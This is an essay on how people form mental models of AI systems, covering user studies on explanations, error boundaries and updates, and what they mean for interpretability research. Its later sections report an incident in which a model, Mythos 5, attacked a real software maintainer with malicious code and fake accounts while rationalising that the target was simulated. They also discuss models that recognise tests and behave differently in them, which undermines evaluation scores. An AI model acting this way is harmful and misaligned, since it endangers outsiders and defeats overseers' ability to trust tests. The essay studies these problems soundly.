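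People can use human words for a chatbot without thinking it is like a person. In *8bit-GPT* (2025), which had people talk to a chatbot on an old Macintosh operating system, one participant was willing to use such words for simplicity "while keeping the understanding that it is fundamentally just math". Thinking of an agent as purely mechanical can also mislead users. The people who gave Operator or Manus one step at a time treated it as a tool that needed constant direction, so they asked it for less than it could do.

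## Whether it helps to be told how the system works

People can often use a system well enough with a false or incomplete idea of how it works, but a correct one might still help them. Researchers have tested this with a control panel, a music recommender, a game-playing agent and a writing assistant, by explaining the system to some people and not to others and comparing how they did. The explanations generally improved people's understanding, but only sometimes improved their performance.

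### A control panel and the wiring behind it

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) taught 40 people to make one of four indicator lights flash on a panel with a power switch, a selector and two push buttons. Everyone practised the same ten procedures, two for when the panel worked normally and eight for when something inside it had failed.

Half of the participants first studied a diagram of the device's internal parts and passed a quiz on it. The diagram presented the panel as the controls of a weapon from *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship through a booster into two energy stores. The selector connected one store to the weapon, and a button fired the weapon. The other half learned only which controls to use and in what order.

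| Measure | Studied the diagram | Learned procedures only |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct procedures just after training | 82% | 70% |
| Correct procedures a week later | 78% | 71% |
| Use of shortcuts a week later, where one existed | 48% | 16% |

The diagram helped most when an energy store first failed. One procedure for handling this failure took 137 seconds to learn with the diagram and 380 without it. Someone who knows there are two stores can see why they should switch to the other, while someone who doesn't has to memorise a string of arbitrary steps. The diagram made the reasons for the shortcuts clear in the same way. If the booster's light stayed off, no power could reach the weapon, so there was no point in pressing the fire button.

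Learning the diagram also took an average of 1,141 seconds and saved only about 760 seconds of training, so people who studied it spent about 381 seconds more in total. Afterwards they operated the panel about 3.2 seconds faster each time, so they would need about 119 uses (381 / 3.2) to make up the time. This calculation ignores the mistakes they avoided, which could matter far more than a few seconds on a real machine.

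The diagram encouraged one kind of mistake. People who had studied it made fewer mistakes overall, but they gave up without pressing the fire button about 49 times, compared with about 15 for the others. They may have concluded from the lights that pressing it was pointless. They also missed some correct conclusions. If the main store's light was on but the weapon did not fire, the weapon itself had failed, yet most people in both groups switched stores, which could not help.

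### Which information did the work

In a second experiment, ten people had to discover the procedures while thinking aloud. The five who had studied the diagram needed an average of 7.4 actions to find a method that takes at least 7. Four of the other five first found a method that takes only 5 actions, but they needed an average of 26 to find it. On their first attempts at the eight faults, people without the diagram averaged 23.1 actions per fault, compared with 9.2 for people with it. By their final attempts, the averages were 8.2 and 8.4, so practice had made up for the missing explanation.

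Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, then separated the parts of the explanation. He again asked people to work out the procedures themselves, and analysed data from 30 of them. Some learned how the controls connected to the components, some learned the *Star Trek* story, and others learned both or neither. The story-only version included invented physics about matter, antimatter and "energon" rings, but did not mention the controls.

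| What people learned | Average actions per situation |
|---|---|
| Neither the story nor the connections | 24.3 |
| The story and its physics | 17.7 |
| The connections | 6.3 |
| The connections and the story | 6.3 |

The story made no statistically significant difference. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, since each group that did not learn the connections had only five people, but learning the connections clearly helped much more. People needed to know which control affected which path and that power flowed along the paths, but not how an energy store worked or why the system had a booster.

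Kieras and Bovair proposed that an explanation helps only if people can use it to work out what to do. Even a quite superficial explanation can meet this condition. They pointed out that almost everyone can make a telephone call, but very few people know how the telephone network works.

These experiments did not involve a learned agent, but the same principle suggests what to tell people about one. For the thermostat in the British heating trial, "it links temperature to price and ignores the time of day" describes how the user's actions relate to what the system will do. A description of the learning algorithm's mathematics would be more like the energon rings, unless the user could work out that relationship from it.

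### Teaching people about a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues gave 62 people a 15-minute lesson in using their music recommender. Thirty of them were taught for another 15 minutes how it chose songs, including where it got the words it used to compare artists and what it measured in the recordings. Everyone then used the recommender at home over five days. They could rate songs, tell it which descriptions to prefer or avoid, and rule out categories such as music from the 1980s.

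People who had the extra lesson scored higher on questions about how to get the results they wanted, both straight afterwards and five days later. Using the program did not significantly improve either group's average score. But people without the extra lesson became more confident that they understood the program, and their confidence rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. By the end they were about as confident as those who had taken the lesson, though they still understood less.

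The lesson should have helped people steer the program. For example, the program responds better to an unusual description such as "Merseybeat" than to a common one such as "oldies". But people who had the lesson were not significantly more satisfied with their playlists. People's final scores also did not predict how satisfied they were, or whether they thought adjusting the program had been worth the effort.

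Improvement during the five days was a better predictor. People whose scores rose more were more likely to say the effort had been worthwhile, though improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers. They also spent less time using the program. The link between improvement and satisfaction fell just short of statistical significance.

The researchers chose at random who got the lesson, but they could not control whose understanding improved. People may have got better playlists because they understood more, or they may have understood more because they learned from adjustments that happened to work. People with low scores at the start also had more room to improve.

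Kulesza and colleagues favour the explanation that better understanding helped. Among people who had the extra lesson, those who improved more also made more adjustments (a correlation of 0.39), but the others showed no such link (0.01). If making adjustments were enough to teach people, the link should appear in both groups. But with about 30 people in each group, a difference this large between the correlations would arise by chance about 13% of the time, so the argument is only suggestive.

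The lesson may have made people more confident about using unfamiliar software. Confidence rose for 22 of the 30 people who had the lesson and 16 of the 32 who did not, although the difference between the groups also falls just short of significance. The lesson did not seem to burden people, since both groups found the program about equally demanding.

### Explaining a game-playing agent's choices

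*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations of a learned agent on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, it had to choose something on the map to attack. It gained points for harming enemies and lost points for harming friends.

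The agent had learned to estimate six kinds of future reward, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or penalties for damaging a friendly one. A separate neural network produced each estimate, and the agent chose the attack with the highest total:

value of an attack = sum of its six estimated rewards

One type of explanation, reward bars, showed these estimates for every possible attack. Suppose the bars for a large fort were +120 for destroying it and −40 for expected harm to friends, and the bars for a small fort were +70 and −10. The totals would be 80 and 60, so the agent would attack the large fort.

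The other type, called saliency maps, highlighted the parts of the game that most affected an estimate. The program made them by altering one feature at a time, such as turning a large fort into a small one, and measuring how much the estimate changed.

Participants saw reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. At each decision they predicted the agent's attack, then saw what it did along with any explanation their group received. At the end they described how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four facts: that the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

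Only people who saw both types of explanation, the bars and the maps, gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. However, the bars had a significant benefit when everyone who had seen them was compared with everyone who had not. The same comparison for the maps fell short of significance (p = 0.086). These results do not show that either type is useless by itself.

The bars may also have made part of the answer obvious, because they displayed the agent's predicted points. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. But the bars also showed something less obvious. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked friends because it was choosing moves at random to explore. It no longer did this after training, but its estimates still included large penalties for harming friends, even when it was attacking an enemy. Only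 eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars.

Knowing about this flaw would probably not have helped anyone predict the agent's attacks, because the agent seemed never to attack a friend if it had another choice. That knowledge would be more useful to an engineer who wanted to correct the estimates.

Overall, the explanations did not clearly help people predict the agent's decisions. Each of the four groups, including the one with no explanations, did best on some decisions, and nobody seemed to improve with practice. One participant gave up and called the agent "rogue and insane". The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, whereas many people expected it to protect a friendly city from them. The bars seemed to help people predict this behavior, as the two groups with bars did best on all three decisions that involved an enemy tank. On two other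 decisions, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing.

### What the explanations cost

The longer journal version, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, examines how hard people found the explanations. People who saw the bars, with or without the maps, reported significantly more mental effort than those who saw only the maps. People who saw both types also felt short of time. If the two types simply added their separate demands, one would expect

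time pressure with both = pressure with bars + pressure with maps − pressure with neither

People reported significantly more pressure than this. The 2019 version adds that people with both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions, while the other three groups combined did so on 10, although everyone had at least eight minutes per decision.

On three decisions, participants given both explanations made the worst predictions and those given none made the best. For one of these decisions, a participant without explanations correctly picked a target "because it is the lowest health of all of the enemy objects". A participant with both explanations tried to weigh the agent's own health, which side each target was on and how healthy the targets were, and picked the wrong one.

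The experiment cannot show whether combining the maps with the bars caused the extra burden. People who saw only the maps had one row of them, while people who also had the bars could look at up to four rows. The second group may have struggled with the number of maps rather than the combination. Even this small game had 24 bars, and the program could draw five maps for each.

Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people request an explanation when they need one. On four of the 14 decisions, at least three-quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly anyway. Among people who did not see the bars, engineers and experienced strategy gamers described the agent better than others did. This advantage largely disappeared among people who saw the bars, so the bars may help people with less relevant experience most.

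### A writing assistant with planted mistakes

A user's main job with an AI system is often to catch its mistakes. *From Use to Oversight* tested whether explaining how a writing assistant works helps users do this. Its 48 participants had written cover letters before but knew little about AI writing tools. Each had up to 20 minutes to write a letter applying for a customer service job. When they pressed Tab, the assistant suggested up to five ways to continue. They could also type instructions in a separate box, such as to use more positive language.

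The researchers planted one spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. They chose these mistakes because people can easily recognise and correct them.

Half of the participants watched a video of about four minutes on how to use the assistant. The rest watched one of about nine minutes that covered the same material and also explained that a language model produced likely continuations of the letter, that the program filtered them, and that the text in both the letter and the instruction box affected the results. People who watched the longer video averaged about 2.4 correct answers to three questions about how the assistant worked, compared with 1.2 for the others.

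The researchers expected this knowledge to give people more control over the assistant. They found no significant difference in how often people requested, accepted or edited suggestions, how many instructions they wrote, or how much of the letter was their own. People accepted 69% of suggestions after the longer video and 65% after the shorter one. But with 24 people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

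A commercial grammar checker found more mistakes per word in the finished letters of people who had learned how the assistant worked. The group averages were 0.67 standard deviations apart. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen letter from this group would have more mistakes per word than one from the other group about 68% of the time. Two of the researchers also rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone, and found no significant differences.

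In a follow-up analysis, about 23% of the suggestions people accepted after the longer video contained a planted mistake, compared with 15% after the shorter one. If people had chosen without reading, the share would have been about 40%, so both groups avoided many of the mistakes. For a 300-word letter, these averages correspond to about 3.3 accepted suggestions with mistakes after the longer video and 1.8 after the shorter one.

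The researchers suggest that learning how the assistant worked may have made people trust it too much. People who watched the longer video rated the assistant as easier to use, at 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.9, but this difference did not meet the stricter threshold the researchers had set to account for multiple comparisons. Both groups mostly disagreed that the suggestions were free of errors. The researchers also suggest that people who knew how the assistant worked may have paid more attention to what the suggestions said than to their spelling.

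There are several reasons to doubt that the knowledge itself caused the extra mistakes:

- The longer video took more than twice as long, so people may have been more tired or less attentive afterwards. Five of the 24 who watched it then gave the wrong answer to a simple question about whether the assistant used AI, while everyone who watched the shorter one got it right. The researchers suspect that they misread the question.
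- Two-thirds of those who watched the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the others. When the researchers allowed for native language, the videos' effect on accepting flawed suggestions was no longer significant. They do not report the same adjustment for mistakes in the finished letters.
- The analyses of accepted suggestions were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests.
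- A pilot with eight people had pointed the other way. There, 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked contained mistakes, compared with 22% for the others. A pilot this small is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to want a repeat of the experiment.

The result is therefore better evidence that the explanation failed to help than that it did harm. It fits Kieras and Bovair's principle, because nothing the researchers list in the longer video would help someone notice a misspelled word. The list also leaves out the extra step that caused the mistakes, in which the program rewrote two of the suggestions. People learned something true about the assistant, but it had little to do with the mistakes they needed to catch.

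### When knowing the mechanism seems worthwhile

The table combines these results with a judgement about what they imply for learned agents. Only some of those judgements rest on direct tests.

| Task | Does it help to know how the system works? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a new procedure | Yes, if the explanation connects the controls to their effects | Direct tests with the control panel. Extending this to learned agents is an inference |
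| Dealing with a fault | Often | Direct tests of working around faults in the panel. Whether it helps people repair a learned agent is an inference |
| Teaching or adjusting an agent | Perhaps | An inference from the link between improvement and worthwhile effort in the recommender study |
| Repeating a familiar procedure | Less after practice, though it can help people remember the steps and work faster | Direct tests with the panel |
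| Predicting an agent's next action | Sometimes, but too much information can get in the way | Direct tests with the game agent |
| Catching spelling and grammar mistakes | Apparently not | One direct test with the writing assistant |

The control panel experiments contradict the strongest version of the claim that users don't need an accurate model of how a system works. People without the diagram could learn the procedures, but they took longer to learn some of them and found far fewer shortcuts. However, the panel had so few parts that the diagram could show how they all connected, while an explanation of a large neural network has to leave out most of the mechanism.

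Explanations may be more useful for supervising a system when they describe the conditions under which it acts. *From Use to Oversight* cites a 2020 driving study by Gaspar and colleagues. In that study, people who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control, which bears directly on when a driver should brake, were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than people who knew only how to operate it.

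The result for the writing assistant might also have been different if it had made another kind of mistake, such as inventing a previous job for the applicant. Someone who knew that the assistant produces likely continuations of the text, and does not look up the applicant's history, would have a reason to check every factual claim in its suggestions. The experiment did not test this, and the applicant would probably notice an invented job anyway. Knowing how the assistant works would be more useful to someone writing about an unfamiliar subject.

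## When a working model fails, and what this means for interpretability

A mental model that serves a user well can stop working in three ways. The conditions can change, so that a proxy rule no longer predicts what the agent will do. The maker can update the agent. Or the user may need to foresee rare mistakes, and a long run of successes gives little information about those. Researchers who study the inside of AI models face the same problems. They have better tools, but they are also accountable for more.

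### Carrying a model over to new tasks

Users change the conditions themselves whenever they give a familiar system a new kind of task, and they then have to guess how far its ability extends. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) measured such guesses among 203 online workers in the United States. Each participant answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system.

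A third of the participants never saw true scores. On average, they expected another person to beat them by 0.8 points out of 12 and an AI to beat them by 3.0. Participants also expected an AI's performance to vary less from topic to topic than a person's. Those who saw the true scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and only slowly after that.

Language models have improved so much since the study took place in January 2023 that high expectations about trivia may now be correct. The assumption that an AI is about equally good at everything is riskier. WordBot, for instance, gave bad hints about places three times as often as about food. Someone who makes that assumption about a chatbot will take good answers about history as a reason to trust its tax advice. Participants could correct their estimates because they received a score for every set on every topic,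 but a chatbot user receives no scores and may not recognise a wrong answer in a subject they know little about.

### Learning where an AI goes wrong

To use an AI's advice well, a person needs to know the AI's error boundary, meaning which cases it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people learn this boundary, using a simulated assembly line. An AI called Marvin advised participants on whether each object was defective. Participants could accept the advice, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and lost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing.

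The researchers had made the rule for defects random, so participants could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin. If p is the chance that Marvin is wrong about an object, accepting its advice earns on average

4 × (1 − p) − 16 × p = 4 − 20p

cents. It is therefore worth accepting only when p is below 20%.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One participant first learned to override it on small red circles, and was surprised when it also failed on small blue ones. She learned to override those too, then made a mistake on another red one before she realised that colour was irrelevant. Most of her wrong decisions came before about round 45. Until then, her idea of when Marvin failed was too narrow, but it still earned her money on many objects.

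Participants earned more when Marvin's mistakes followed one pattern, such as red squares, than when they followed two. They generally earned less when the objects had more features. Randomness also made it harder to learn when Marvin would be wrong. When Marvin was wrong about 70% or 85% of the objects in the pattern and no others, participants improved with practice. When it was wrong about 85% of the objects in the pattern and 15% of the rest, the share who made the best choice stayed near half.

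The payoffs may partly explain this last result. Outside the pattern, accepting Marvin's advice earned an average of 4 − 20 × 0.15 = 1 cent, so participants who overrode it there lost very little and had little reason to learn. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove people who were not trying. This probably removed some who tried but never found the boundary, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

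A less accurate AI can be the better adviser if its mistakes are easier to recognise. Suppose a person earns 4 cents for accepting correct advice, loses 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earns nothing for rejecting advice. One AI is wrong about 20 objects in 100, all of them small circles. Someone who knows this accepts its advice on the other 80 objects and earns $3.20. Another AI is wrong about 10 objects in 100 at random. Its mistakes can't be predicted, so the best policy is to accept all its advice, which earns 90 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 200 cents, or $2.00.

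### When an update moves the mistakes

An update can make an AI more accurate and still leave its users worse off, as Bansal and colleagues had found in earlier work that *Beyond Accuracy* summarises. The new version may fail on cases that users have learned to trust. The researchers call an update backward compatible if the new version stays right where the old one was right, and they measure this as

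compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Marvin's payoffs can show how such an update causes harm. Suppose the old version is wrong about all 20 small circles in a batch of 100 objects and right about the rest. The new version is right about the circles but wrong about 10 large squares. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the new version is right about only 70 of the 80 objects the old version got right, so its compatibility is 87.5%.

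| | Old version | New version, old habits | New version, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are right | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Recommendations the user accepts | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Accepted recommendations that are wrong | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Earnings | $3.20 | $1.20 | $3.60 |

When an update introduces a mistake on an object where the user trusts the AI, the user loses 16 cents instead of earning 4, a difference of 20 cents. When it fixes an old mistake, the user gains nothing until they notice and stop overriding the AI. They may take a long time to notice if they keep overriding, just as drivers who always brake early can't find out whether the car would have stopped.

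Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers train updates with a penalty for mistakes on cases the old version got right. This is practical for a classifier with a fixed set of test cases. For a chatbot or a driving system, the developer would first have to find out which cases users rely on, and these differ between people. The Tesla drivers who reset their trust after each update used a cruder method, but it protected them against mistakes no developer had thought to check for.

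### How little a clean record proves

Marvin made mistakes often enough for people to find a pattern. When mistakes are rare, a user may have no examples to learn from. If the chance of failure on each use is p, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is about 5% when p is 3/n, so n uses without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in n. After 300 uses without a failure, the true rate could still be 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failure-free uses.

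Few users will ever collect that many, but a company can run 30,000 tests in a day. However, the calculation assumes that future uses resemble past ones. It doesn't hold if the tests leave out the conditions that cause the failure, or if the system behaves differently because it is being tested. Looking inside the system might help with both problems, which is one of the main reasons for interpretability research.

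### Judging an explanation by the predictions it allows

Interpretability researchers need a way to tell a good explanation of a model from a merely plausible one. One standard is simulatability, under which an explanation is good if it helps an outsider, either a person or a program, predict what the model will do.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, give the example of a model whose stated rule is that it refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This would be a silly rule to follow, but if the model does follow it, the explanation is excellent, because anyone could use it to predict the model's refusals. They measure simulatability with a score that earlier researchers had devised:

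gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

A gain of 1 means the explanation removes every wrong prediction, 0 means it makes no difference, and a negative number means it makes predictions worse.

Pres and colleagues asked a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to state its rules for handling different kinds of risky request. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then predicted whether Llama would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without the rules. At the start, the rules made Gemini's predictions slightly worse (a gain of −0.09).

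The researchers then used reinforcement learning to bring the model's rules and its behaviour closer together. When they trained only the rules to fit the behaviour, the gain rose to 0.81. Training only the behaviour to fit the rules made the model much safer, reducing the share of successful attacks on a standard set of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%. But the gain fell to −0.29, which means the rules were a worse guide to the model's behaviour than no rules at all.

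The score measures what the explanation adds to an outsider's predictions, not how good those predictions are, so it doesn't show that the model had become less predictable. If Gemini's predictions had been right 60% of the time without the rules, a gain of −0.29 would mean that its accuracy with them was 60 − 0.29 × 40, or about 48%. If they had been right 90% of the time without the rules, its accuracy would have fallen only to about 87%. A model that refuses anything that sounds harmful could be very easy to predict even if its account of itself adds nothing to those predictions.

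A second test of the same training gave a different result. Gemini read the rules and wrote new requests that the model should refuse if it followed them. The untrained model refused 36% of these requests, which rose to 62% after training the behaviour and to 92% after training the rules. So the model trained on behaviour followed its stated rules more often than the untrained model in this test, even though the rules were a poorer guide to its behaviour in the first test. A researcher who reports that an explanation "predicts behaviour" therefore needs to say which cases it predicts, and how well someone could predict them without it.

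Another experiment in the paper resembles the sugar factory studies. The researchers trained a model to imitate 100 biased coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. For half of the coins, they also taught it to state that chance. For the others, the model could generate suitable strings of heads and tails, but the chances it stated matched its own flips less closely than giving the average every time would have. After the researchers rewarded statements that matched the flips, the statements became much more accurate, even for ten coins left out of this training. The model's flips had already reflected each coin's chance, but its answers had not drawn on that information.

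These results come mainly from one small model, and the outsider making the predictions was another AI. They do not show that ordinary people would predict a chatbot better after reading its rules. Pres and colleagues also found that without extra safeguards, the training tended to produce rules such as "be safe", which fit almost any behaviour and so are of little use for prediction.

### The case for partial understanding

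Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's interpretability teams have replaced the aim of explaining whole networks with more practical ones. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. Lindsey describes a preference for research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. On this view, researchers do not need a complete account of a network to catch it misbehaving or work out why it did.

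This position involves more than judging models by their behaviour. One of Lindsey's reasons for urgency is that a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less informative as newer models do more of their work without putting it into words. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. He also notes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and researchers can look for evidence of that in its internal activity.

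*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this purpose. A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works. The tool has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but did not say so.

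The training rewards descriptions that allow the activation to be rebuilt accurately, but does not directly reward true ones. A description could therefore work as a proxy rule does, by containing something correlated with what the activation represents. Partly for this reason, the researchers checked their findings with independent methods, which is much more than most users can do with their own theories. A partial tool that has passed such checks can provide strong evidence that something is present, but weaker evidence that something is absent, because a description may leave out what matters.

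Some researchers are more hopeful about complete accounts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's work, finds that individual neurons are predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do. The descriptions are tested partly by using them to predict when a neuron will fire, which applies simulatability to one small part of a network. Like Cammarata's estimate, these results concern the parts, not the behaviour of the whole network.

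### When a model can recognise a test

An incident in July 2026 made the case against relying on behaviour more concrete. During security tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was supposed to attack a practice target. Instead, it tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted but treats the incident as serious.

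In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, so the researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with a program imitating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

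After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when the researchers let it continue, it went on with the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits, so anyone who had predicted its behaviour by asking it would have been badly wrong. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

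Its written reasoning was a poor guide too. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants keep these files too, so the file is not evidence either way. Every plainly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was a simulation, which would have made the attack acceptable. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept such arguments and raise no alarm.

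The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which an attack on an outsider might help them complete a security task. Safeguards against cyber misuse were off. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it did not. The Mythos and Opus models are Anthropic's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
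|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score, but their stated reasons suggest they would respond differently if an attack became easier. GPT-5.5 might start attempting it, while Opus 5.5 would still have a reason not to. If the stated reasons are the real ones, we can predict this difference without a full account of either network, though not from attack rates alone.

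The low scores of Anthropic's newer models have another possible explanation. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, in the AI safety sense. The newer models, which attacked rarely or never, raised this possibility much more often. The score from a set of tests is a mixture:

observed rate = a × rate when the model recognises a test + (1 − a) × rate when it does not

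Here, a is the share of runs that the model recognises as tests. Suppose one model attacks in 1% of runs, whether or not it recognises them as tests. Another recognises 90% of tests and never attacks in them, but attacks in 10% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests. Both attack in 1% of test runs. In real use, if nothing looks like a test, the second model would attack ten times as often as the first. More tests of the same kind would not distinguish the two models, just as more levels with the coin by the wall could not distinguish Ana's theory from Ben's.

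Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the improvement to better alignment. They also note that GPT-6 Astra's attacks may overstate what it would do to a real target, because its reasoning stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. The findings cover only security tasks and rely heavily on what the models wrote, which is hard to verify. Even so, they advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that the situation is simulated, as Mythos 5 did in a case involving a real person.

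One way forward is to measure how much recognising a test changes behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases where recognising a test affected a concrete choice. Anthropic found strong signs of this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Researchers would need both to work out how the model behaves when it does not recognise a test.

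The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Lindsey's team and AISI agree that behaviour alone is not enough, and Lindsey wants tools that look inside models for much the same reasons that AISI gives for distrusting its own scores. The positions differ on how much reassurance partial tools can provide. If a tool finds that a model recognised a test without saying so, a good score is suspect, but finding nothing does not show that the score is sound. An explanation that met Hilton's strict standard might show that, but researchers have met the standard only for tiny networks.

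### From users to researchers

Householders can heat their homes with a false theory of the thermostat, but this does not show that researchers can do without an account of the mechanism, because the two groups have different goals. A user needs good results in their own life, usually notices when something goes wrong, and can often fix it, so the expected loss from a false belief is small. But a company or government institute has to vouch for a system across everyone's uses, including those nobody has tried yet.

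Suppose a chatbot makes a dangerous mistake once in a million requests. A person who sends it 20 requests a day would wait about 137 years, on average, to see one. A company that handles 100 million requests a day would have about 100 a day. At that scale, the company has to address a problem that an individual user can reasonably ignore.

Detailed explanations may still be useful to researchers, even though they overwhelmed people playing a strategy game. Those participants were novices working against a time limit. Researchers can spend months on one incident, build software to sort through the details, and test an explanation by changing something and running the model again. Järviniemi and colleagues could replay the moment before the attack with one fact changed, an option a driver doesn't have when trying to find out whether a car swerved at a junction because of a shadow.

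However, access does not guarantee an answer. Anthropic searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning Mythos 5 showed in a similar incident, but could not identify a single root cause. It did find that such reasoning had become less common across its production models over time.

Other lessons from users do carry over to researchers, because they concern what evidence can show, whatever the skill of the person using it. A theory that fits every observed case may still be a proxy for the correct one, so researchers should test it on cases where rival explanations predict different results. The control panel and writing assistant experiments also suggest asking which decision an explanation is supposed to improve. For example, an accurate account of how a network handles grammar will not help someone decide whether to let it run unsupervised for a day.

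The user studies are also relevant to what interpretability researchers might offer the public. Bansal and colleagues point out that an explanation can describe how a system works without making clear when it will fail, and they see promise in explaining the error boundary itself. A driver could use a warning that the car tends to change lanes too late before turns, even without knowing why. Rules like those in the Self-CTRL experiment could give users similar warnings about a chatbot's refusals, provided someone outside the company checks the rules against what the chatbot does during long tasks as well as what it says when asked.
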